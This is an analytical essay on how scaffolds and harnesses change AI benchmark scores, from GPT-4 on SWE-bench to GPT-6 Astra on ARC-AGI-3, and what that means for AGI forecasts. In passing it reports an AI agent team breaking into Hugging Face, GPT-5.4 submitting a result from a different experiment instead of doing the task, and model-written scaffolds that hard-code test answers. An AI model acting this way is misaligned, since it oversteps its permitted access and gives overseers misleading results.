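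It is also unclear how to combine gains. Multiplying the gains from tools, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and choosing among 100 solutions gives more than 120,000. GPT-3 with all four would then match a model trained with about 1,900 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, which is absurd. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns but didn't have the data to measure them. A later paper, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments are needed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports such experiments for changes to training itself. They tested several training algorithms on a small version of GPT-2, and a gain of 2 means reaching the same prediction accuracy with half the compute.

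### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

Early SWE-bench results are the clearest historical example of how much a scaffold can matter. The benchmark gives an agent a software project and a description of a real fault in it, then checks the agent's patch with tests the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) reported that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems with an early retrieval-based scaffold and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR.

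The two results come from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment, so the better scaffold may also have used much more computation on each problem. Still, someone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated what people could do with GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that developers should keep testing a model after its release, since outsiders may write a better scaffold for it.

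Changing the problems could matter as much as changing the scaffold. Many of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct patches. OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to screen them, and released 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, with the best open-source scaffold in both cases. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty. (That scaffold was Agentless, which has no open-ended loop, so a more agent-like design was not automatically better.)

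Epoch AI later concluded that the scaffold determines performance on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's raw abilities do. SWE-bench added a ranking that runs every model in the same minimal loop, which makes comparisons easier and fairer but doesn't show what each model could do in the scaffold that suits it best. A change of scaffold can also make scores jump over time without any new model. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

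OpenAI stopped using the benchmark that same month. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct patches. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so bad tests could account for most of the remaining failures. Leading models had also learned some of the solutions in training. The benchmark is therefore of little use for judging current systems, though neither problem explains much of GPT-4's jump from 2.7% to 28.3%.

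### How forecasters count these gains

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such gains "unhobbling" in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his view, a trained model has abilities that people can't use until they remove some obstacle, such as the lack of a web browser. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, the term covers step-by-step prompts, reinforcement learning from human feedback, tools, scaffolds, larger context windows and other improvements made after initial training.

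Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He writes in his abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024) event that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year. At that rate, an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would be worth about eight months of progress, and one with a gain of 20 about 16 months. This conversion is only as reliable as the figure for the gain, which usually applies to a few tests. It also gives a single jump, so a forecaster who repeats it every year is assuming that people will keep finding new enhancements.

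His main chart leaves out unhobbling, which he treats as a qualitative change, from chatbot to agent, on top of growth in effective compute. He concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". His argument therefore depends quite heavily on unhobbling, which has no measured trend.

The word "unhobbling" also suggests that the ability was already in the model. That fits GPT-4 on SWE-bench, where the same model did far better with a different scaffold. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because training changes the model and may give it new abilities. If scaffolds only release abilities a model already has, their gains for any one model should eventually run out, while further training could keep producing gains.

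Todd divides recent progress into four drivers:

1. larger pretraining runs
2. reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason
3. letting models think for longer about each question
4. scaffolds that turn models into agents

He expects all four to continue until at least 2028. Aschenbrenner's unhobbling is spread across the last three, so the two accounts divide progress differently, and a forecaster can't add a number from one to a number from the other.

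Todd's drivers also overlap. His ways to improve agents include better scaffolds, better reasoning models, training on more images and video, and reinforcement learning on the agents' own tasks. Only better scaffolds leave the model unchanged. According to 80,000 Hours, agents' time horizons doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months once developers applied reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning explains the faster growth, the speedup came mostly from training the models.

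### When training takes over the scaffold's work

People first got models to reason step by step by asking for it in the prompt. By 2022, researchers were fine-tuning a model on reasoning it had generated itself. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, a model that produces long chains of reasoning without being told to. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing, while o1 scored 70%, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant subject. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, considers several hypotheses and goes back when it finds a mistake. In 2023, models had needed scaffolds such as Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts to do this.

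80,000 Hours describes a general way to absorb a scaffold's gains into a model. Developers let a model think for a long time, or make many attempts, and keep the best answers. They train a new model on those answers so that it can produce almost the same ones immediately. Then they let the new model think for longer and repeat the process. Developers therefore use the scaffold's extra computation once, during training, instead of on every question. This method works best where a program can check the answers.

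Models also learn in training some of the tool use and teamwork that scaffolds used to supply. Toolformer learned when to call a calculator, and companies now train agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Todd says recent training has also rewarded cooperation, and that this enabled the large team of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Some of the scaffold has to remain because another program must run the tools a model requests, however well the model learns to request them. The scaffold also has to keep the model's notes, at least until models can learn continuously.

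Absorption makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose that a scaffold makes a model draft an answer, check it and revise it, and that developers then train the next model to do this by itself:

| | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 58% | 60% |

The old model scores 40% alone and 55% with the scaffold, while the new model scores 58% alone and 60% with it. A forecaster who adds the scaffold's 15-point gain and the new model's 18-point gain to the original 40% would expect 73%, not 60%. Someone already using the scaffold gains only five points from the new model. The scaffold's main benefit was to provide 15 of the 20 points of improvement before the new model existed.

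Forecasters can make the same mistake with trends. METR's time horizons already include whatever the agents' scaffolds contribute. After extrapolating the horizons, moving the date of AGI earlier to allow for future unhobbling is reasonable only if scaffolds will improve faster than they did during the trend.

Scaffolds can still matter as models absorb what earlier ones added. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from an enhancement than smaller ones. For example, the small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all. A better model may therefore make the old scaffold unnecessary but allow a more ambitious one, such as a team of agents that a weaker model couldn't have kept on task. Tests from 2025 and 2026 that run one model in several scaffolds show how much the choice of scaffold still matters. The safest series for a forecast is the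 best score achieved with any scaffold at each date. It counts each gain only once, although it can't show how much of the rise came from the model.

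## The same model under different scaffolds

GPT-4's jump from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite did not come from a controlled experiment. A better method is to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Five papers from 2026 do this in some form, and a sixth compares five scaffolds on one model. All six are available as preprints, so their results may not have passed peer review. They also seem to disagree: in some, changing the scaffold moves one model's score by more than 25 percentage points, while in another the scaffold accounts for 1.5% of the explained variation.

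### Separating the model from the scaffold

In a crossed design, researchers test every model in every scaffold. They can then split each average score into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is the distance between a model's average across all scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same thing for a scaffold's average across all models. The interaction is what remains: how much better or worse a particular pairing does than those effects predict. Here is an invented example with two models and two scaffolds:

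| | Plain loop | Loop with a planner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The planner adds 40 points to Model A and nothing to Model B, so the average gain of 20 points matches neither model's result. Which model is better also depends on the scaffold, since B leads by 30 points in the plain loop and A leads by 10 with the planner.

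Researchers often summarise such a table by giving the model, the scaffold and their interaction each a share of the variation. They square each effect and add up the squares over the four cells. The model effects are 5 points up or down, which gives 4 × 5² = 100. The scaffold and interaction effects are both 10 points up or down, which gives 400 for each. The model therefore accounts for 11% of the variation, the scaffold for 44% and the interaction for 44%. But the interaction belongs to the model and the scaffold jointly, so the scaffold's share could be either 44% or, with the interaction included, 89%, and both figures are defensible.

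The shares of variation also depend on which models the researchers choose. Suppose they add a Model C that scores 5% in both scaffolds. The scores for A and B stay the same, but the scaffold's share falls from 44% to about 5% and the model's rises from 11% to 86%. It is therefore safer to start with how many points a particular model gains or loses between scaffolds.

### How far one model's score can move

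In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026), an independent researcher, tested five models, each with the same three scaffolds. GAIA's questions are meant for general assistants and typically require several steps of searching the web, reading files or running code. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

One scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plans under one prompt, carries out the plan under another, and judges the answer under a third, which can send the work back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a single plan without using tools and then follows it under a fresh prompt. These are the scores on the harder questions:

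| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The gap for Opus is 14 points in this table, but Starace's headline figure is 28. A software fault at Anthropic cut short many of the Claude runs, nearly all of them in the two planning scaffolds, and the table counts those runs as failures. Leaving them out raises Opus to 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, 28 points above ReAct. The 28-point gap assumes that the interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as the others. The fault tended to occur after the scaffold had removed earlier web addresses from a crowded context, so it probably affected long runs on hard questions more than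 short runs on easy ones. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser but lacked the search tool and text editor that the planning scaffolds had, so part of Opus's gap may come from the tools rather than the loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is a cleaner test. Their scores were within about 4 points of each other for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5. But moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11. This is a real example of the kind of interaction shown in the invented table, and Starace's statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally.

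To save money, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. Models normally do a lot of planning in that mode, so the planning prompts may have supplied something that users would usually get anyway.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found an even bigger gap. Their benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's own code and data. They ran each model in a research scaffold called CORE-Agent, in the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and in the coding agent sold by the model's developer (Claude Code or Codex):

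| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

GPT-5.4 solved 44 points more of the benchmark in Codex than in CORE-Agent. With only 39 tasks each score is rough, but the 95% confidence intervals are 36% to 66% in CORE-Agent and 83% to 99% in Codex, so chance can't explain the difference. Someone who tested both companies' models only in CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 was 49 points better than GPT-5.4. Someone who used OpenCode would put GPT-5.4 ahead by one task. (The models' reasoning settings vary between some cells of the table, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex.)

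In one task, for example, the agent had to run a program that trains a classifier and report its accuracy. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong place, so the input folder looked empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the same broken links with correct ones and got the right answer. In Codex, GPT-5.4 hit a crash instead, found the cause, changed one setting and finished the task. The fault in CORE-Agent therefore lowered the score only when the model failed to repair it, and GPT-5.4 was clearly capable of some repairs.

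Across the benchmark, agents that fixed the original code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that gave up on it and wrote their own version succeeded 68% of the time. Codex fixed the original code in 82% of cases and CORE-Agent in 49%. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

Two scaffolds with the same score can also solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found differences in which problems were solved when they compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 problems and the others between 102 and 119. All five had 52 solved problems in common, and together they solved 184.

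Hao and colleagues are too generous when they treat the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed as room for a better scaffold. An agent's results vary from run to run, so the best scaffold may have missed some of them by chance. Suppose that it solves 100 of the problems half the time. One run would solve about 50 of them, but five runs would solve about 97 at least once. A scaffold that combined all five scaffolds would also have to pick a correct patch from the five. The gap between the best scaffold and the rest, which is 28 to 45 problems, or 9 to 15 points, is a more useful measure.

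### When the differences are mostly noise

Run-to-run variation is a much bigger problem in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the paper, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o) each attempted 15 tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, once in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's success rate by up to 26.7 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another.

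A difference of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15. If the scaffolds made no difference and every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the best and worst of four scaffolds would still differ by about four tasks on average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is about as large as the spread and that they found no statistically significant differences.

They nevertheless point out that the scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for only 0.8%. With 180 runs, chance alone would give the four scaffolds about 1.7% and the three models about 1.1%. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models, even on τ-bench.

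### How much of the work the scaffold does

The strongest case for the model's importance comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built a testing framework called Corral, with tasks in eight scientific areas, and ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in an unknown solution.

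In Ríos-García and colleagues' statistical model, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation. The paper's abstract attributes 41.4% to the "base model", but the analysis assigns that figure to reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate sets of questions in each area. The area and the breadth of the task accounted for another 30.1%. Measured reasoning ability isn't quite the same as the choice of model, but the raw scores support the general conclusion. In nearly every area, scores varied more among the three models than between the two scaffolds.

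The scaffolds, however, were almost the same. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. In the other, it outputs tool calls in a structured format that the developer's interface reads. Both used the same tools, task prompts and step limits. The 1.5% therefore measures the effect of changing how a model expresses an action, not the effect of adding a planner, a checker, a memory or better tools. The choice of models also allowed for large differences between them, because GPT-4o is more than a year older than Sonnet 4.5.

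In another experiment, they inserted the opening steps of an earlier successful run into an agent's history before it began a task, so that it started with the right tool calls and results already in place. In the machine-learning tasks, which follow a standard procedure, one or two of these steps were enough for agents to beat their normal score. In chemical analysis, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, early steps didn't help, and agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. A scaffold that only starts the agent in the right direction would probably not help much with the chemistry tasks.

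Ríos-García and colleagues go further and claim that poor scientific reasoning persists whatever the scaffold. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. But all those runs came from one scaffold, because the other didn't record explicit reasoning. Neither scaffold included anything designed to make the agent go back to neglected evidence.

At the opposite extreme, a scaffold can do so much that the model hardly matters. The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues uses ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, removes totals and duplicate records, and submits the rest. The benchmark's original scaffold used ordinary code to retry failed downloads, fetch every page, clean the data and submit it. In this set-up, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and Claude scored 97.5.

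Zhang and colleagues then had the models do these steps themselves. They compared seven models on a task with duplicate records, running each model five times in each scaffold and checking the submitted records against the correct ones:

| Model | Scaffold does the steps | Model does the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 each | 1.0 each |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.4 |
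| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 each | 0 each |

With the original scaffold, the models all submitted the same data, and the choice of model accounted for none of the variation. When the models did the work themselves, an agent got either everything right or nothing right, depending on the model.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked whether strong models can write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tests were four sets of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. A builder, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, saw 5% of the questions with their answers and wrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini. Over 57 runs, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.763, and the best one reached 0.912. On average, the scaffolded GPT-5.4-mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, which scored 0.619 with a bare prompt.

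Some of these scaffolds answered the questions themselves instead of leaving them to the model. In BigToM, one of the four sets, the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change, and several builders turned this into a rule that a program could apply. About half of the scaffolds contained a solver of this kind. Such a system might break the rule in Metaculus's weak AGI question against sub-systems specialised for particular tests.

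### Why the results disagree

Most of the conflict disappears when the comparisons are arranged by how much changes along with the scaffold:

| Comparison | What changes | Largest effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Corral | How the model writes a tool call | 1.5% of explained variation |
| GAIA, planning scaffolds only | When the agent plans, and whether anything checks its answer | 23 to 26 points |
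| GAIA, all three scaffolds | The same, plus the tools | 23 to 28 points |
| CORE-Bench | The whole program around the model, including its faults | 44 points |
| Story questions | A bare prompt or code written for the test | 42 points |
| ComtradeBench | Whether the scaffold or the model does the work | 100 points |

(The ranges for GAIA depend on whether the interrupted Claude runs count as failures.)

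The type of task explains less of the disagreement. A scaffold can do more where people know the right procedure in advance, which is why a short program is enough for BigToM but not for identifying an unknown molecule. But Corral includes several procedural areas, and the choice of scaffold made little difference in most of those too. If task type were the main reason, the scaffold should have mattered there.

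Many of the largest gaps are large because the comparison scaffold was weak. GPT-5.4's 44-point gap depends on comparison with a scaffold that had broken links to its data. Qian and colleagues compared their scaffolds with a single bare prompt, which led to correct answers on only 41% of a set of two-option questions. Guessing would get about 50%, so many of the failures were probably answers in an unusable format or misunderstandings of the question. All of their scaffolds enforced an answer format.

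The gaps are smaller between scaffolds that both work reasonably well. On CORE-Bench, the developers' own scaffolds beat OpenCode by 8 to 13 points with reasoning settings matched as closely as possible. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart. Hao and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with eight existing methods for building or improving scaffolds, on 13 sets of tasks in programming, data science, maths and the use of phone apps. The eight methods averaged between 55.6% and 60.6%, though they differed more on individual sets. Their own method averaged 66.2%. If we include the five scaffolds on GPT-4o, a typical gap is about 5 to 15 points. The main exceptions are Haiku and Gemini on GAIA.

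Sample size explains the τ-bench result but not the others. It also limits Corral, which has 25,000 runs but only two scaffolds. More runs make the score of each pairing more precise, but they can't show how a third scaffold would perform. Zhang and colleagues mention two broader comparisons: Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds, and Harness-Bench, which crosses scaffolds and models in a six-by-eight grid. Grids of this size are a much better basis for a claim about scaffolds in general. Headline figures are biased upward because they are the largest of many gaps; Starace's 28 points, for example, is the largest of ten.

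Tuning to the benchmark matters most for the scaffolds written by other models. Qian and colleagues show that their scaffolds did not simply memorise the sample questions, since they scored only about 0.02 higher on the sample than on the full set. But the full set contains the same kinds of question in the same formats, and a rule for answering BigToM questions is unlikely to help with anything else. Hao and colleagues likewise gave their method about 20 sample tasks from each set. Such gains are useful to a company with one repetitive job to automate, but they are weak evidence of how close a model is to doing most cognitive tasks, which definitions of AGI usually require.

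### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

If better models need less scaffolding, scaffolds matter mainly in the early stages of a two-stage forecast. Starace predicted before collecting the data that the gaps would be smaller for more capable models. With the interrupted runs left out, these were the gaps for the three Claude models, from the least to the most capable:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
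|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Harder questions | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |
| Harder questions, planning scaffolds only | 26 points | 3 points | 1 point |

The prediction holds on the easier questions and fails on the harder ones, and Starace concludes that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink. The bottom row, calculated from Starace's results, weakens this conclusion. It excludes ReAct, which uses different tools, and the gap on the harder questions then almost vanishes for the two stronger Claude models. But Gemini is far more capable than Haiku on these questions, and its score still varied by 11 points depending on the planning scaffold. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that capable models are insensitive to their scaffolds, though differences in tools may explain much of the apparent evidence against shrinkage.

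Qian and colleagues found a clearer drop in gains for the stronger model. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which starts from a much higher score. The average gain was 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.110 for Gemini. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where its score without a scaffold was no better than guessing. On the other three sets, it gained about 0.01 on average, compared with about 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini had almost no room to improve on one of these sets, where it already scored 98%, but on another it started at 82% and the scaffolds made it slightly worse.

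Part of any such shrinkage comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Suppose a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by 2.7. A model that starts at 50% rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but a stronger one that starts at 95% rises only to 98%, a gain of 3. On harder tasks, where the stronger model starts at 50%, it would also gain 23 points. This could explain why Starace's gaps for Opus are small on easy questions and large on hard ones. CORE-Bench gives a weak hint in the same direction, since the newer Opus 4.6 varied by seven tasks between scaffolds and Opus 4.5 by three.

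The results also suggest that scaffolds differ in which models they help. Some do the work for the model, like the original scaffold in ComtradeBench. These help the weakest models most and become redundant once a model can do the work alone. Others organise work that the model still has to do, so they need a model that can use them. Haiku did worse when it had to write a complete plan in advance and follow it, while Gemini got its best score that way. The smallest versions of Toolformer similarly had trouble using their tools. As models improve, we should therefore expect the gains from scaffolds that do the work to disappear, and the gains from scaffolds that organise it to shift to harder tasks. Of these studies, only GAIA tests this at all directly, so this prediction is a reasonable guess and not an established finding.

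A typical gap of 5 to 15 points equals only about two to six months of progress at the recent pace. This rough estimate uses METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the log odds of success fall by 0.41 each time the task doubles in length. A scaffold that raises success from 50% to 60% therefore lets the agent handle tasks about twice as long at the same success rate. Task length has recently doubled every four months, so this 10-point gain equals about four months of progress.

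These figures hold only if a gain on GAIA or CORE-Bench carries over to METR's tasks, which nobody has shown. They also apply only when one decent scaffold replaces another. A forecaster who compares a model in a broken or badly matched scaffold with a model in a good one could mistake the effect of the scaffold for a year or more of progress. Uneven tuning could also affect METR's own series. Starace notes that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting the scaffolds for two of their models and less on the others.

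## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president suggested that the AGI era had begun. The launch post reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which no leading model had reached 1% in March. The organisation that makes the games had also run Astra in its own, plainer harness, where it scored 62.7%. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses became part of a public argument that month about whether AGI already existed.

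### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that test part of that ability. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

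The games have no instructions or stated goal, and they avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. A player has to explore, work out the rules from what happens on the screen, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they played it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

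To score an agent, the foundation counts its actions on each level and compares them with a human baseline. It ranks everyone who finished the level by how few actions they took, and uses the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people finished. If h is this baseline and a is the agent's count, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula printed in the paper also squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text caps a level's score at 115%.) Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. The foundation stops a run at five times the human action count, when the level would earn only 4%.

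The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The weighted scores add up to 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent gets 37% for the game. The foundation also caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so the agent could not have got more than 10/15, or 67%, however fast it was. The total score is the average over all games.

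Only actions inside the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason for an hour before each move, or write a program that simulates the game, without losing points. The score is therefore unusually sensitive to the harness, since anything that helps a model remember or simulate what it has seen can reduce repeated exploration.

### The launch rules and OpenAI's two settings

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the foundation's policy was to report official scores without a harness, meaning that every model got the same short prompt and no tools, apart from any that its developer ran behind its API. A program still sent the model each frame and carried out its move. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and a Grok model with 0.10%.

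The foundation wanted to measure general intelligence rather than people's skill at building scaffolds for puzzle games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two examples. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let it run code to search its own history of moves. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation took this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. That seems too strong, because neither game was among the original three, so the Duke harness apparently helped a great deal with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another.

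OpenAI challenged the policy on 29 July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of Sol's early moves.

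OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises older text. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI tested its own model, and only on the public games. The foundation refuses to use those for official scores because they are easier and anyone can tune a system to them. Using the public games matters less when comparing a model with itself. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI published only the combined effect of the settings, so nobody outside the company can tell which one contributed most.

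### What Astra scored in each harness

By the time Astra came out, the foundation was testing models both ways. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the context-management features of the model's own developer. For Astra, it preserves what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the "opaque reasoning state", meaning private working that passes from one request to the next without the testers being able to read it. It also uses compaction when the conversation gets long. These are the scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps for testing models, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

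| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

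The better harness was also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with reasoning off as with low reasoning effort. A likely explanation is that with reasoning off, the model writes all its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With low effort, some of that working goes into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

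In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning off. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, that is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, the adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve, so it must also help in some other way, most likely through its handling of long conversations. ARC Prize didn't report results with only one of these two features switched on.

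OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but the post did not say that the other two scores came from the plainer harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The table's comparison spread widely, and The Next Web admits repeating it.

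That is still a huge improvement. OpenAI's July experiment makes it possible to compare the two models roughly in both kinds of harness:

| | Plain harness | Working state kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 37. Switching from Sol to Astra raised the score by 49 points in the plain harness and 62 in the other, and these figures probably understate Astra's lead because the semi-private games are harder. The Next Web's headline is therefore a little unfair. No harness is known to have brought Sol anywhere near 99.9%.

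Other groups have reported near-perfect scores with an older model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official result is 30.16%. Strands Agents used its own harness, an open-source toolkit for building agents, which saves every frame to a log and lets the model search the log, write scripts and test plans before it acts. The post mentions 734 scripts across 25 games, which is the number of public games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on another harness, the other 110 games are not available for general academic use. The 99.95% is therefore a vendor's own figure and apparently comes from an easier set of games than the 30.16%. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

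### Which score to believe

ARC Prize argues that using the same Standard harness for every model makes results comparable across companies. If each company brought its own harness, a higher score might reflect only a better summariser. ARC Prize also argues that the Standard harness provides all the information a model needs to solve each game, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

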